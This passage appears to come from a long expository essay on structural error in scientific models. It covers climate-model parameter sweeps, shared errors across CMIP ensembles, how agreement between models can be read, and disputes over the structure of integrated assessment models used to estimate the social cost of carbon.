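A discrepancy fitted to past data describes the model's error under past conditions, and a new policy may take the system outside them. If the discrepancy is modelled as a Gaussian process centred on zero, the correction shrinks towards zero far from the measured points, and the prediction there comes from the uncorrected model. If the machine's owners plan to run it at an effort of 20, a correction learned from efforts below 4 is of little use to them.

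A policy can also change something that is not among the model's inputs. Suppose the owners switch to a cheaper oil that raises the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 0.10. At an effort of 3, where they have plenty of measurements, the machine now delivers 1.5 instead of 1.7. The corrected model still predicts 1.7 with a small margin of error, because all the data came from the old oil and x does not include the type of oil.

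Some statisticians have tried to make extrapolation safer by estimating the true settings more accurately. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, split the gap into a part due to wrong settings and a part that would remain at the true ones. To separate the two, the analyst must assume an average for the remaining part over some set of conditions, by default zero. For the simple machine, assuming a zero average over all efforts up to 4 would give an efficiency of about 0.575. Assuming it only for efforts up to 1, where friction is slight, would give 0.63, much closer to the true 0.65. So the method can work well if the analyst knows where the model is nearly right.

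*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) extends the approach and applies it to mirrors used in making computer chips. The new method was much better than existing methods at predicting how the mirrors would behave at temperatures far above those in the data. This is good evidence that extrapolation is possible when the same physics continues to operate. The predictions could still be wrong if a new process begins only at a higher temperature.

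### When no setting fits all the observations

A sweep can still reveal that a model's structure is wrong. If some settings match one observation and others match another, but none match both, the fault is not in the settings. Yang and colleagues found such a conflict in their 100 runs of CAM6, where no run matched the global averages of both the heat the planet radiates to space and the amount by which clouds reduce it.

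An empty result can also mean that the search was too sparse. If the observations confine each of five settings to 5% of its range, the acceptable region is about three ten-millionths of the space, and a million random combinations will probably all miss it. So when no combination survives, the method calls for a second search with about a hundred times as many. If there are still no survivors, the conflict counts as structural error.

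The usual response to such a conflict is to widen the tolerance until some settings pass. Yang and colleagues instead remove the conflicting observations from the fit and give the modellers a list of them. They reason that an observation the model can't reproduce will pull the settings towards wrong values that partly hide the fault, much as friction pulled the machine's efficiency down to 0.565.

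The researchers first tested the method on ten of the model's own runs, treating each in turn as the observations. The true settings were always within the ranges that the method kept. Because the same model produced the data and was fitted to it, this shows that the method can find the right settings when the model's structure is right.

Fitting the model to real satellite data was a harder test. A first round cut the space of plausible settings to 0.29% of its original size. With 34 settings, trimming each range by only about 16% would shrink the space by the same amount. After a second round, the best run had smaller errors across latitudes than the model at its default settings for all six quantities used in the fit.

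The model still had trouble matching both outgoing heat and the effect of clouds. In that best run, the global average of outgoing heat was 3.4 watts per square metre too low and the cloud effect was 1.2 too low. When the team ignored the cloud observations, one of the best runs got outgoing heat right to within 0.04, but its cloud effect was 4.9 too low.

In another run of the method, the team loosened the tolerance and kept more of the suspect observations. One of these, rainfall between 45 and 50° south, restricted the size at which cloud ice turns to snow to a narrow, wrong range. As a result, the estimated cloud effect near 50° north became more certain but less accurate. Yang and colleagues don't claim that tolerating structural error is always harmful, because their method gives every observation equal weight and other methods do not.

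I think this is the most valuable use of a sweep for finding omitted mechanisms, but it has limits. The emulator's margin of error can hide a conflict. A conflict shows only which observations disagree, so scientists still have to work out what is missing. Chemists knew about the Noxon cliff, a misfit of this kind in the ozone case, for years before they could explain it. Dropping an observation from the fit does not repair the model, so a planner who uses it still gets predictions from the faulty structure.

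### Omissions that leave no trace in past data

A conflict appears only if the missing mechanism affected something that people measured, in a way that no setting could imitate. Some mechanisms fail this condition because they start only beyond a threshold that the system has not yet crossed, as with the fish stock whose records all come from years of plenty. Others are too slow. Stainforth and colleagues calculated climate sensitivity from the first 15 years after carbon dioxide doubled, and warned that processes lasting centuries could change the final figure.

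A mechanism that has acted with constant strength throughout the record is also hard to detect, because the fitted settings can absorb its effect. The oil in the machine is an example, since its effect would become visible only when somebody changed the oil. Finally, a plan may set off a process that has never operated on a noticeable scale. Before industry released CFCs, the air contained too little chlorine for reactions on polar clouds to make a hole in the ozone layer, so a model without those reactions could have matched even a perfect ozone record from those years.

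## Many climate models and the errors they share

If one model's equations leave out a process, one remedy is to consult models with different equations. Climate scientists routinely do this by having groups around the world run the same experiment, and they call the resulting set of runs a multi-model ensemble. The models differ in their equations as well as their parameter values, so the ensemble can show failures that a parameter sweep over one model could not. How much the ensemble adds depends on how different the models are.

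### How the project gathers its runs

Most of these ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in the 1990s. Its organisers design the experiments, supply input files such as past greenhouse gas levels, and maintain a public archive of results, but they do not build the models. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) lists the few runs that every modelling centre must complete to take part. These include a control run under the conditions of 1850, a run in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, and a simulation of the years 1850 to 2021. Most other experiments are optional.

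Any centre that completes the list can contribute, and over 100 models took part in phase six. The organisers considered choosing models in advance for phase seven, partly to save computing, but decided against it because they could not know how widely the models' future climates would differ until the centres had run them. Ranking the models was also difficult, because including more measures of performance made the models differ less overall and made any weighting more arbitrary.

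These are good reasons to admit everyone, but membership then depends on which groups have the money, staff and interest to take part. Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model*, note that such collections are unflatteringly called "ensembles of opportunity". In the better collection that Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) describe in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, the models would be a fair sample of possible structures, and each structure would appear as often as scientists think it likely to be true. Even this collection would reflect only what scientists currently believe, so it would leave out any mechanism nobody had thought of.

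Phase seven is now producing its first results. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expected more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. About 14 centres said in a November 2025 survey that they intended to deliver their first runs by 1 July 2026, according to input4MIPs' *2026-02-12 update* (2026). The archive was ready to accept data on 4 June, a few weeks late. By 16 November, scientists were presenting early results at a seminar run by EERIE, a European project that builds detailed ocean and climate models. Most of the published evidence on shared errors still concerns phase six and earlier.

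### Family trees of models

Climate modellers often start from someone else's code. A group may take a whole atmosphere model and attach its own ocean model, or copy a formula for clouds from a published paper. The new model gets a new name, and a user who sees only the name may assume it is independent.

Some of these relationships show up in the models' output. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how their temperature or rainfall varied from place to place and over time in control runs. Models from the same institution fell close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmosphere component. But ancestry can't always be worked out from output. Kuma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Remmers and others built a set of river-basin models from known parts, tried to reconstruct the family tree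 from the results, and could not recover all of it.

Kuma and colleagues therefore traced the ancestry of the code itself for 167 models, using papers, CMIP records and the centres' websites. Of these models, 114 had taken part in the third, fifth or sixth phase of CMIP. They concentrated on the atmosphere, because clouds cause most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity. Their draft divides the models into 14 families, and the published version has 12 main ones, according to *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023). The number is partly a matter of choice. The two largest families share an ancestor, but Kuma and colleagues separated them because they had split in the 1980s and grown very diverse.

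In phase six, three families supplied about 70% of model runs, up from 52% in phase five and 50% in phase three. A run here means one version of a model, so a centre that submits three versions counts three times. The largest family descends from an American model with public code, and the second from a European weather model that many centres can license. Models with private code have few descendants. A family can therefore grow because its code is easy to obtain, whether or not it is the most accurate.

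To measure the effect on the results, Kuma and colleagues gave each founding model the same weight and divided that weight at every branch of its tree. Average climate sensitivity was 0.47 °C higher in phase six than in phase five when every run counted equally, but only 0.06 °C higher with the new weights. Much of the apparent rise may therefore have come from families with high sensitivity submitting more runs. However, the weighting increased the gap between the phases in the heating caused by doubled carbon dioxide, from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square metre.

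Models that share code can still simulate different climates. Two phase-six models, the American CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2, have very similar atmosphere components, yet Dunne and colleagues give their climate sensitivities as 5.2 °C and 2.5 °C. Sensitivities varied widely within the largest family in phase six, whereas all six models analysed from a British family were more sensitive than average. A model's ancestry can therefore help identify possible duplicates, but it doesn't show how similar two models are.

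Models can also share errors through their inputs. In February 2026 a CMIP user found a mismatch between the historical ozone file and the one for the control run. The corrected historical file contained about 10% more ozone, according to CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), a page of notices from the project's international office. The project's leaders advised every centre that relied on the file to repeat its historical simulation if possible. In April the office reported that two files of future emissions had wrongly set emissions from burning vegetation to zero. People caught these mistakes quickly because the files are public. If they hadn't, models with entirely different code could have had the same error.

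### The effective number of models

A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that n models estimate the same quantity, such as the warming by 2100. Each model's error has variance σ² (the square of its typical size), and the errors of any two models have correlation c. Averaging the models reduces only the part of the error that they do not share. The variance of the average's error is

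σ² × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n.

For m models with independent errors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

For 40 models and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the effective number of models is 40/12.7, or about 3.

| Models | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
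| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1 |

Adding models soon helps very little, because the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation between the models' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 40 models to 100 is equivalent to adding about a tenth of an independent model.

If all the models omit the same mechanism, and that omission causes their whole error, every model has the same error. The correlation between their errors is 1 and the formula gives n/n = 1, so forty such models provide no more information than one.

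Real models also have individual errors, which can make a shared omission harder to notice. Suppose 40 models leave out a process that would add 1 °C of warming, and their individual errors scatter around this shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. An analyst who treats the models as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.5/√40, or about 0.08 °C, for their average. But the average is about 1 °C too low, more than 12 times the calculated standard error. The analyst can't discover this by comparing the models with one another, because the shared error cancels when one result is subtracted from another, so estimating it requires observations.

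Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with the observed climate of the twentieth century. According to Kuma and colleagues, they found an effective number of about 8. Pennell and Reichler used other methods, but in the formula above, 8 would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.09. They also found similarities across all the models, not only among those from the same centre. Their estimate applies to errors in simulating the recent past. The correlation could be much higher in a future where a process missing from every model becomes important.

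Palmer and colleagues ran a different test on 18 simulations made for the IPCC's fourth assessment. For each place, they used observations from 1971 to 1990 to find the temperature below which the coldest third of seasons fell. In an accurate ensemble, about a third of the simulated seasons should also fall below it. The team allowed for chance by accepting anything from 24.7% to 42.5%. Only 16% of the globe passed for June to August, and 19% for December to February. In many parts of the northern hemisphere, more than 70% of simulated June to August seasons fell below the threshold. The result shows that pooling the models had not made their errors cancel. Modellers have improved their models since then, and they usually subtract such biases before making projections.

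*Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) explains that assessments often report a plain average of many models because it generally matches today's climate better than any one of them. Rougier has shown that the average can do better even if the models' errors don't cancel. Suppose one model is 3 °C too warm in Paris and 1 °C too warm in Rome, and another is 1 °C too warm in Paris and 3 °C too warm in Rome. Each has a mean squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Their average is 2 °C too warm in both cities, so its mean squared error is 4, which is lower than either model's.

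Using models with different structures still helps. Palmer and colleagues compared seasonal forecasts from five European models with forecasts from a single model that had random terms added. With nine runs in each set, the five-model set was clearly better in 24 of 180 comparisons and clearly worse in three. They then combined the runs with random terms with a parameter sweep over a second model. This combined set did better than an equally large selection of runs from the five models in 19 comparisons and worse in nine. So two models that are deliberately varied can do slightly better than five that are not, at least for forecasts a few months ahead.

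### Models that warmed too much

In phase six, some models had much higher climate sensitivities than scientists thought likely from other evidence. The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C, well below CESM2's 5.2 °C. According to Dunne and colleagues, some models also simulated more warming over the historical period than was observed.

A plain average of the models would have passed this error on to governments. The assessors therefore combined the models' projections of global temperature with observed warming and separate evidence on climate sensitivity, which gave less weight to models that had warmed too much. They also described many regional changes at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, instead of at a given date. A model that warms too fast reaches that level too early but may still simulate regional rainfall at that level reasonably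 well. Kuma and colleagues point out that other parts of the assessment still used a plain average.

This was a clear improvement, because it used an observation to correct an error that many models shared. But past warming is only one measure of a model's quality. Dunne and colleagues cite work by Swaminathan and others in which many of the high-sensitivity models scored very well on other measures. A model can also match past temperatures because two of its errors cancel, and they may not cancel in a warmer world. Kuma and colleagues describe a comparison by Haughton and others in which weighting models by performance improved the average but worsened the estimate of uncertainty, while weighting them by independence improved both.

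Weighting models by performance can count against a model for including a process that the others leave out. Only one phase-six model, the American GFDL-ESM4, represented soil microbes explicitly, and it was among the least accurate for soil carbon, so weighting by that measure would have given it little influence. Dunne and colleagues take its poor accuracy as a sign that adding a process can expose other errors. Weighting also cannot add a process to the average if no model contains it.

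### A Pacific trend outside the models' range

In recent decades, the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern part has cooled slightly. On average, the models show the opposite pattern. Dunne and colleagues report that the observed trends in the tropical Pacific and in the Southern Ocean, around Antarctica, lie at the edge of the range of the phase-six models or outside it.

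The models may respond wrongly to greenhouse gases and other human influences, or the trend may be largely a natural fluctuation of a size that the models seldom produce. In either case the models would share a fault, but a wrong response would matter more for the long-term forecast, since a natural fluctuation should eventually reverse.

Recent work increasingly links the two regions. Changes in the Southern Ocean seem to affect the tropical Pacific over several years, probably through clouds between them, and the tropics affect the Southern Ocean in turn. Dunne and colleagues name two things the models may lack: the mixing of heat by ocean eddies, which are too small for most models to represent directly, and fresh water from melting Antarctic ice. Most climate models don't simulate the ice sheets, so modellers would have to add the meltwater as an input. The organisers of phase seven wanted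 to supply a meltwater file but could not validate one in time, so many of the new models may also leave out the meltwater.

The cause was still unsettled in late 2026. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) describes the November seminar, which included sea-surface temperature trends from some of the first phase-seven data. CLIVAR, an international programme of ocean and climate research, will support a three-day workshop in January 2027 to test the new models against historical trends and to separate natural fluctuations from human influence.

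The answer could also affect how the models that warmed too much should be treated. Dunne and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Kyle Armour and others argue that the pattern of ocean warming has slowed global warming and biased estimates of sensitivity based on the historical record. If they are right and the pattern later changes, some of the models that ran too hot over the past century may be less wrong about the next one. The assessors used observed warming to correct for the models' shared tendency to run hot, but the models' shared error in the pattern of ocean warming may make that observation hard to interpret.

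### What agreement between models shows

Pirtle (2010) and two co-authors asked what it means when climate models agree, and philosophers of science have debated the question since. Wendy Parker gave the best-known sceptical answer in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). She argued that even if all of today's models predict the same change, scientists can infer that the change is likely only if they have reason to think that at least one of the models is probably accurate enough on that question. They generally lack such a reason, she argued, because nobody designed the ensemble to cover all the plausible structures and the models have no long record of successful forecasts of this kind. She also rejected the argument that each further model should raise confidence as another witness would, because nobody has shown that the models are independent enough.

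Elisabeth Lloyd has defended a more favourable view of agreement among models. The models differ in many of their assumptions but have a common core, in which greenhouse gases trap heat and warm the planet. Laboratory physics and many kinds of observation support that core and other parts of the models directly. She argues that the core gains further support when models that represent clouds, oceans and land surfaces differently all reproduce the observed warming by including greenhouse gases.

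On Jonah Schupbach's account of robustness, which Eric Winsberg has applied to climate models, a new model adds support if it could have ruled out a rival explanation of the existing models' agreement. Suppose that ten models predict warming, and a critic suspects that a faulty cloud formula common to all ten is responsible. An eleventh model with a different cloud formula would test that suspicion. If it also predicted warming, the critic's explanation would become less plausible. An eleventh model with the same formula would give much the same result whether or not the critic was right.

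By this standard, agreement among models is good evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because modellers have varied most of the assumptions that might have produced the result by accident. But when every model omits the same mechanism, their agreement is poor evidence that the mechanism would not change the outcome. The models may agree because they all omit it, and adding another model without it cannot rule that out. Parker's objection therefore applies most strongly to detailed predictions about conditions that nobody has observed.

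Scientists can sometimes learn more from models that disagree. Williamson and colleagues describe a method called an emergent constraint, which looks across models for a relationship between something measurable today and a future change in climate. In their first example, snow retreats as the climate warms and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Models differ almost threefold in the strength of this effect, but those in which it is strong during the spring melt also tend to have a strong effect under climate change. The relationship is similar in three generations of models, so scientists can measure the spring effect by satellite and use it to narrow the range of forecasts.

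Having many model structures is a real benefit because a parameter sweep over one model might miss such a relationship. The method still assumes that the real climate follows the same relationship as the models. Williamson and colleagues list things that could make it fail, including a process missing from all current models and code that many models share.

### An ice-sheet collapse told as a storyline

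Sometimes scientists know that most models lack a mechanism but cannot yet represent it well, as with the Antarctic ice sheet in the IPCC's sixth assessment. Much of the ice in West Antarctica rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland. If the edge of the grounded ice retreats down this slope, the ice there is thicker and flows into the sea faster, so the edge retreats further. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability and first described it in the 1970s.

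Marine ice cliff instability is a more recent and more disputed idea. Floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. If the shelves break up, they may leave cliffs tall enough to collapse under their own weight and expose taller cliffs behind. Dunne and colleagues say that phase-six climate models represented interactions between land and ice too poorly to project a collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet. Separate ice-sheet models covered some of the missing processes, but hardly any included collapsing cliffs.

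Averaging the results would have hidden the problem. Suppose 39 models that leave out ice-cliff collapse give 0.8 m of sea-level rise, and one model that includes it gives 2 m. A reader who saw only the average, 0.83 m, would not know that one model contained a different mechanism.

The assessors gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100 under very high emissions, based only on processes that they thought the models represented reasonably well. They separately described a storyline, an account of how events could physically unfold, without giving it a probability. In it, ice shelves break up earlier than projected, both kinds of instability begin around Antarctica, and Greenland also loses ice faster than expected. They used an ice-sheet model with collapsing cliffs and a survey of experts to judge how far the sea might rise, and concluded that they could not rule out a rise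 approaching 2 m by 2100, and 5 m by 2150.

An engineer planning a flood barrier can test it against 2 m of sea-level rise without knowing how likely that is. The storyline provides a stress test that the main ensemble could not. The engineer must still decide how much to spend on protection against an event of unknown probability, and others may ignore the storyline because it gives no probability. The storyline exists only because glaciologists had identified the mechanisms. In 1980 no chemist knew enough to write a similar storyline about the ozone hole.

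## Climate economics: two studies that disagree about structure

A government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions needs to know how much harm warming will do, but physical climate models do not calculate that harm in money. Economists therefore combine a simplified climate model with a model of the economy to form an integrated assessment model. Two large studies have compared how much these models' results depend on the numbers put into them and on their structure. A 2018 study found that the numbers mattered more for nearly every output. A 2024 study of a single output traced most of the variation to structure.

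### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a sum of money

*Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) lists six parts of a typical analysis. Economists project future emissions, the resulting amount of greenhouse gas in the air, the warming it causes, and the economic output lost to that warming. They also estimate the cost of cutting emissions and choose a rule for comparing losses at different dates.

The best-known result is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To find it, economists can run the model twice, with an extra tonne in one run, and compare the harm in every later year. They then discount future harm, counting it for less the later it comes. Harm worth $100 a century from now counts as about $14 today at a discount rate of 2% a year and 47 cents at 5.5%.

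Nicholas Stern's and William Nordhaus's analyses used roughly those rates. Stern's implied a social cost above $200 a tonne, and Nordhaus's about $20 or less. Pindyck points out that Stern would also have found a low cost with Nordhaus's inputs.

American agencies used the figure to judge whether a regulation was worth its cost. *How Should We Value the Future?* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025) reports that President Trump signed an order soon after his inauguration in January 2025 directing them to stop considering it.

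### The damage function

The damage function is the equation that turns warming into lost output. In DICE, the model that Nordhaus developed, the share of output lost at a warming of T degrees is

aT² / (1 + aT²).

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) takes a = 0.002388 from the 2008 version of DICE. The table compares this formula with one that uses T³ instead of T² and has a coefficient chosen to give the same loss at 3 °C.

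| Warming | Loss with T² | Loss with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| 10 °C | 19% | 44% |

These formulas would be very hard to tell apart using data from a world that had warmed by 1 or 2 °C, but at 10 °C one gives more than twice the loss of the other.

Weitzman thinks even the 19% loss is implausibly mild. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, it ends up about 55 times as large as today. A 19% loss leaves it 44 times as large, equivalent to growing by 1.9% a year. An analysis that uses this formula will therefore make extreme warming look unimportant almost whatever else it assumes. In fairness to Nordhaus, Weitzman adds that the formula was meant only for small amounts of warming.

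Warming might slow economic growth instead of taking a share of each year's output. Pindyck gives two reasons to expect this. Some losses, such as destroyed ecosystems, are permanent, and money spent on adapting to heat is not available for research or new factories. He also cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years, in which Dell, Jones and Olken found that higher temperatures reduced growth rates.

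Suppose that warming settles at 3 °C. The DICE formula then subtracts 2.1% of output every year. If the same warming instead lowered growth from 2% to 1.9% a year, the economy would be 9% smaller than otherwise after one century and 18% smaller after two. Sweeping a cannot reproduce this growing loss, because changing a changes the share subtracted but still leaves it the same every year.

### Six models on one grid

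*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compared six well-known models. The simplest, DICE, had 25 equations and a single global region. The most elaborate, IGSM, joined a full climate model to a 16-region model of the economy. Some of the larger models were too slow to run thousands of times, so the team split the work into two tracks.

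On the first track, the modellers ran each model over a grid of three inputs: population growth, growth in output per person (the team's measure of productivity) and climate sensitivity. Each input took five values centred on the model's usual one, for a total of 125 runs per model. For population growth, the other four values were half a percentage point and one percentage point a year above and below the usual rate. The team then fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results as an emulator. The formulas explained more than 99.5% of the variation in temperature.

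On the second track, the team estimated how likely different values of the inputs were. It took the uncertainty about population from an Austrian research institute and the uncertainty about climate sensitivity from a published study. For productivity, it surveyed economists who study long-run growth, and 13 gave complete answers. Their answers implied a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points in annual growth. Over 90 years, that much extra growth would make an economy about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise be.

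Finally, the team drew a million combinations of the inputs and ran them through each model's formula. Averaged over the six models, the median warming by 2100 was 3.8 °C above the 1900 level, with a 5% chance of more than 5.5 °C. To measure the effect of structure, the team compared the spread of the six models' average results with the total spread.

| Output | Standard deviation of model averages ÷ total standard deviation | Share of variance |
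|---|---|---|
| World economic output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide in the air, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damages, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

Gillingham and colleagues label the figures in the middle column fractions of variance, but define them in a footnote as ratios of standard deviations. Standard deviations don't add up the way variances do, so the ratios have to be squared to give shares, as in the last column. Structure then accounts for only 7% of the variance in temperature, which strengthens the team's main finding. It accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance in the social cost of carbon, an exception the team acknowledges.

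The team concluded that analysts who measure uncertainty by the differences between models will greatly underestimate it. For temperature in 2100, the standard deviation of the models' averages was 0.26 °C, while the total standard deviation was 0.95 °C. The warning is sound and agrees with the results of the climateprediction.net experiment.

But the study left little room for structure to affect the results. The models' central projections were very similar, and the team thinks this is probably because modellers had adjusted them after earlier comparisons. The modellers also tuned productivity in each model so that growth covered the same range. The team measured structure by the models' averages, so it counted differences in how the models respond to an input as part of the uncertainty about inputs. Those differences were large. An extra degree of climate sensitivity raised the temperature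 in 2100 by about 0.4 °C in one model and by nearly 1 °C in another. The models also differed much more at the extremes, which stress tests are usually about, than in their medians. The warming with a 1% chance of being exceeded ranged from 5.6 to 7.2 °C across the models.

The results for damages are less reliable than the rest. Only three of the six models, DICE, FUND and WITCH, had a damage function, so the team left uncertainty about damages out of the grid. When the team checked the quadratic formula against a million runs of the full FUND model, the formula's standard deviation was off by about 1% for most outputs but by 44% for damages.

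Gillingham and colleagues list seven kinds of uncertainty, including coding mistakes and "an erroneous theory". Of these, they measured uncertainty about parameters and, to a limited extent, uncertainty about the model. A mechanism missing from all six models would come under erroneous theory and would add nothing to any figure in the table.

### What 147 studies changed

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, started from published results instead of running models. They reviewed more than 2,800 abstracts and found 147 studies, published between 2000 and 2020, that gave 1,823 original estimates of the social cost of carbon. They recorded 31 features of each estimate, such as the discount rate and whether warming could slow economic growth. For emissions around 2020, the mean was $132 a tonne and the median $39, because a minority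 of the estimates were very high.

Most of these studies took a simple model and changed one or two things about its structure. Moore and colleagues could therefore compare estimates with and without a change, often within the same study. Several changes raised the social cost by around half:

- a better model of the climate and carbon cycle;
- lasting damage to economic growth;
- tipping points in damage;
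- limits on how far extra goods can make up for lost nature.

The estimated social cost of carbon more than doubled, on average, when a dollar lost by a poor person was counted as worse than a dollar lost by a rich one. It tended to be lower when policymakers in the model could learn as they went.

The team also divided up the variance in the logarithm of the social cost. On a logarithmic scale, a change from $20 to $40 counts as much as one from $200 to $400.

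| Feature | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Which model, and doubt about models | 24% |
| Lasting damage to growth | 13% |
| Climate and carbon cycle | 7% |
| Numbers in the damage function | 6% |
| Limits on replacing nature | 5% |
| Learning | 5% |
| Uncertainty about population and the economy | 5% |
| How fast the value of extra income falls | 4% |
| Weighting losses by income | 3% |
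| Climate tipping points | 0% |

Two further features accounted for 1% each. Moore and colleagues attribute 35% to the discounting and damage-function parameters together, and most of the rest to structure. The boundary between the two is less clear than this split suggests, because their climate and carbon cycle category includes climate sensitivity, one of the three numerical inputs in the 2018 study, and two named models can differ in their numbers as well as their equations. Still, lasting damage to growth is clearly structural, and its share was more than twice that of the damage-function parameters. The odds that a study had included it were about eight times as high among the top tenth of estimates.

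The 0% share of variance attributed to climate tipping points is not evidence that they are unimportant. Tipping points, such as the self-reinforcing retreat of an ice sheet, appeared in only about 2% of the literature, and a feature that is rarely included cannot explain much variance, however large its effect. Suppose that including some mechanism doubles the social cost. If half of all estimates include the mechanism, it adds 0.12 to the variance of the logarithm. If 2% include it, it adds 0.009, about a thirteenth as much. If no estimate includes it, it adds nothing.

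### Asking the authors what is missing

The published studies reflect what researchers found interesting or easy to model, so Moore and colleagues also surveyed the people who had written them. In May 2022 they contacted 176 authors and received 68 responses, 48 of them complete. They asked each respondent for the average social cost in the literature, their own best estimate, and the reasons the two differed.

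On average, the 48 respondents put the literature's estimate at $60 and their own best estimate at $142. More than four fifths gave a best estimate above their figure for the literature. They attributed about two thirds of the $82 gap to model structure, including $13 for limits on replacing nature, $8 each for lasting damage to growth and tipping points in damage, and $7 for tipping points in the climate. They thought a few omissions made the models' estimates too high, and subtracted $5 because models allow too little for adaptation.

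The team also asked modellers whether each of nine structural changes improves an estimate, and converted their answers into the probability that a good model would include it. The average probabilities ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, but the same changes appeared in only 2% to 23% of estimates in the literature. By the modellers' judgement, the literature includes these changes less often than it should.

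This is an inexpensive and useful way to find known omissions, because it turns a general worry about missing mechanisms into a list with a rough dollar estimate for each. But the respondents underestimated the mean in the literature, putting it at $60 when it was $132. They had also all published on this subject, and may favour the kinds of change that they and their colleagues have studied. They attributed only $2 of the gap to "other" causes, which may mean that the list was nearly complete, but they could not have estimated the effect of mechanisms they had not thought of.

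Moore and colleagues then reweighted the published estimates to match the experts' views. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that sort estimates by their features, and queried it about 1,800 times with structures and discount rates that experts favoured. The mean rose from $132 to $283, with a 90% range from $32 to $874. The new mean is higher than most official figures, including those that Canada and several American states use.

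Structure explains only part of the rise. Economists in an earlier survey favoured an average discount rate of 2.3%, compared with 3.4% in the literature, and the lower rate raises the result. With everything else held equal, adding all nine structural changes raised the mean from $186 to $367. The $283 figure is also uncertain, since a second, regression-based method gave a mean of $633. The random forest can only recombine published estimates, so it cannot show how two mechanisms interact if no study has modelled them together.

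### Why both results can be right

The two studies mostly measured different things. The 2018 study by Gillingham and colleagues looked at a range of outputs, including temperature and world output, which depend heavily on how fast the economy grows. Moore and colleagues looked only at the social cost of carbon, and for that output the 2018 study had also found that structure mattered more. The same six models can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about structure, depending on whether the output is the temperature in 2100 or the social cost of carbon.

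The answer also depends on which model structures a study includes. In the 2018 study, the median social cost was $18 in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND. DICE and WITCH have similar quadratic damage functions, and FUND has a different one. The standard deviation of the three medians is about $8.50, but it would be about $2.30 without FUND. Since the average spread within a model was about $7, dropping FUND would cut the share of variance due to structure from nearly two thirds to about a tenth.

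Adding models could move the share of uncertainty due to structure just as far in the other direction. The 2018 comparison included no model in which warming slows economic growth, while Moore and colleagues had many such estimates. They also had a wide range of discount rates, which the 2018 team did not vary as an input. Neither set of models is a fair sample of the possible structures, so neither study can give the share in general. A 2026 study of a hundred structures makes the choice of models more systematic.

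For a stress test, finding that model structure contributes little of the uncertainty is reassuring only about the structures that were compared. Gillingham and colleagues' advice to pay more attention to parameters is good for forecasting temperature but would be poor for testing whether a climate policy could end in disaster, because that depends on the damage function, where the models differ most and the evidence is weakest.

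### The critics and the modellers' replies

Pindyck calls the damage functions in most of these models "completely made up". He points out that one apparent piece of support for them is circular. Nordhaus justified his numbers by citing an IPCC estimate that 4 °C of warming would cost 1–5% of output, but the IPCC had taken that estimate from a survey of integrated assessment models. Good studies show how weather affects harvests and deaths, but they cover short periods and small temperature changes.

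*The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) considers whether random sampling could get round this. An analyst could give the damage function's coefficients probability distributions, run the model many times and report the expected loss. But the same procedure would give a very different answer if she assumed that damage rises with the cube of temperature instead of the square. Pindyck wrote in a later essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), that "we don't even know the correct equations to which those parameters apply".

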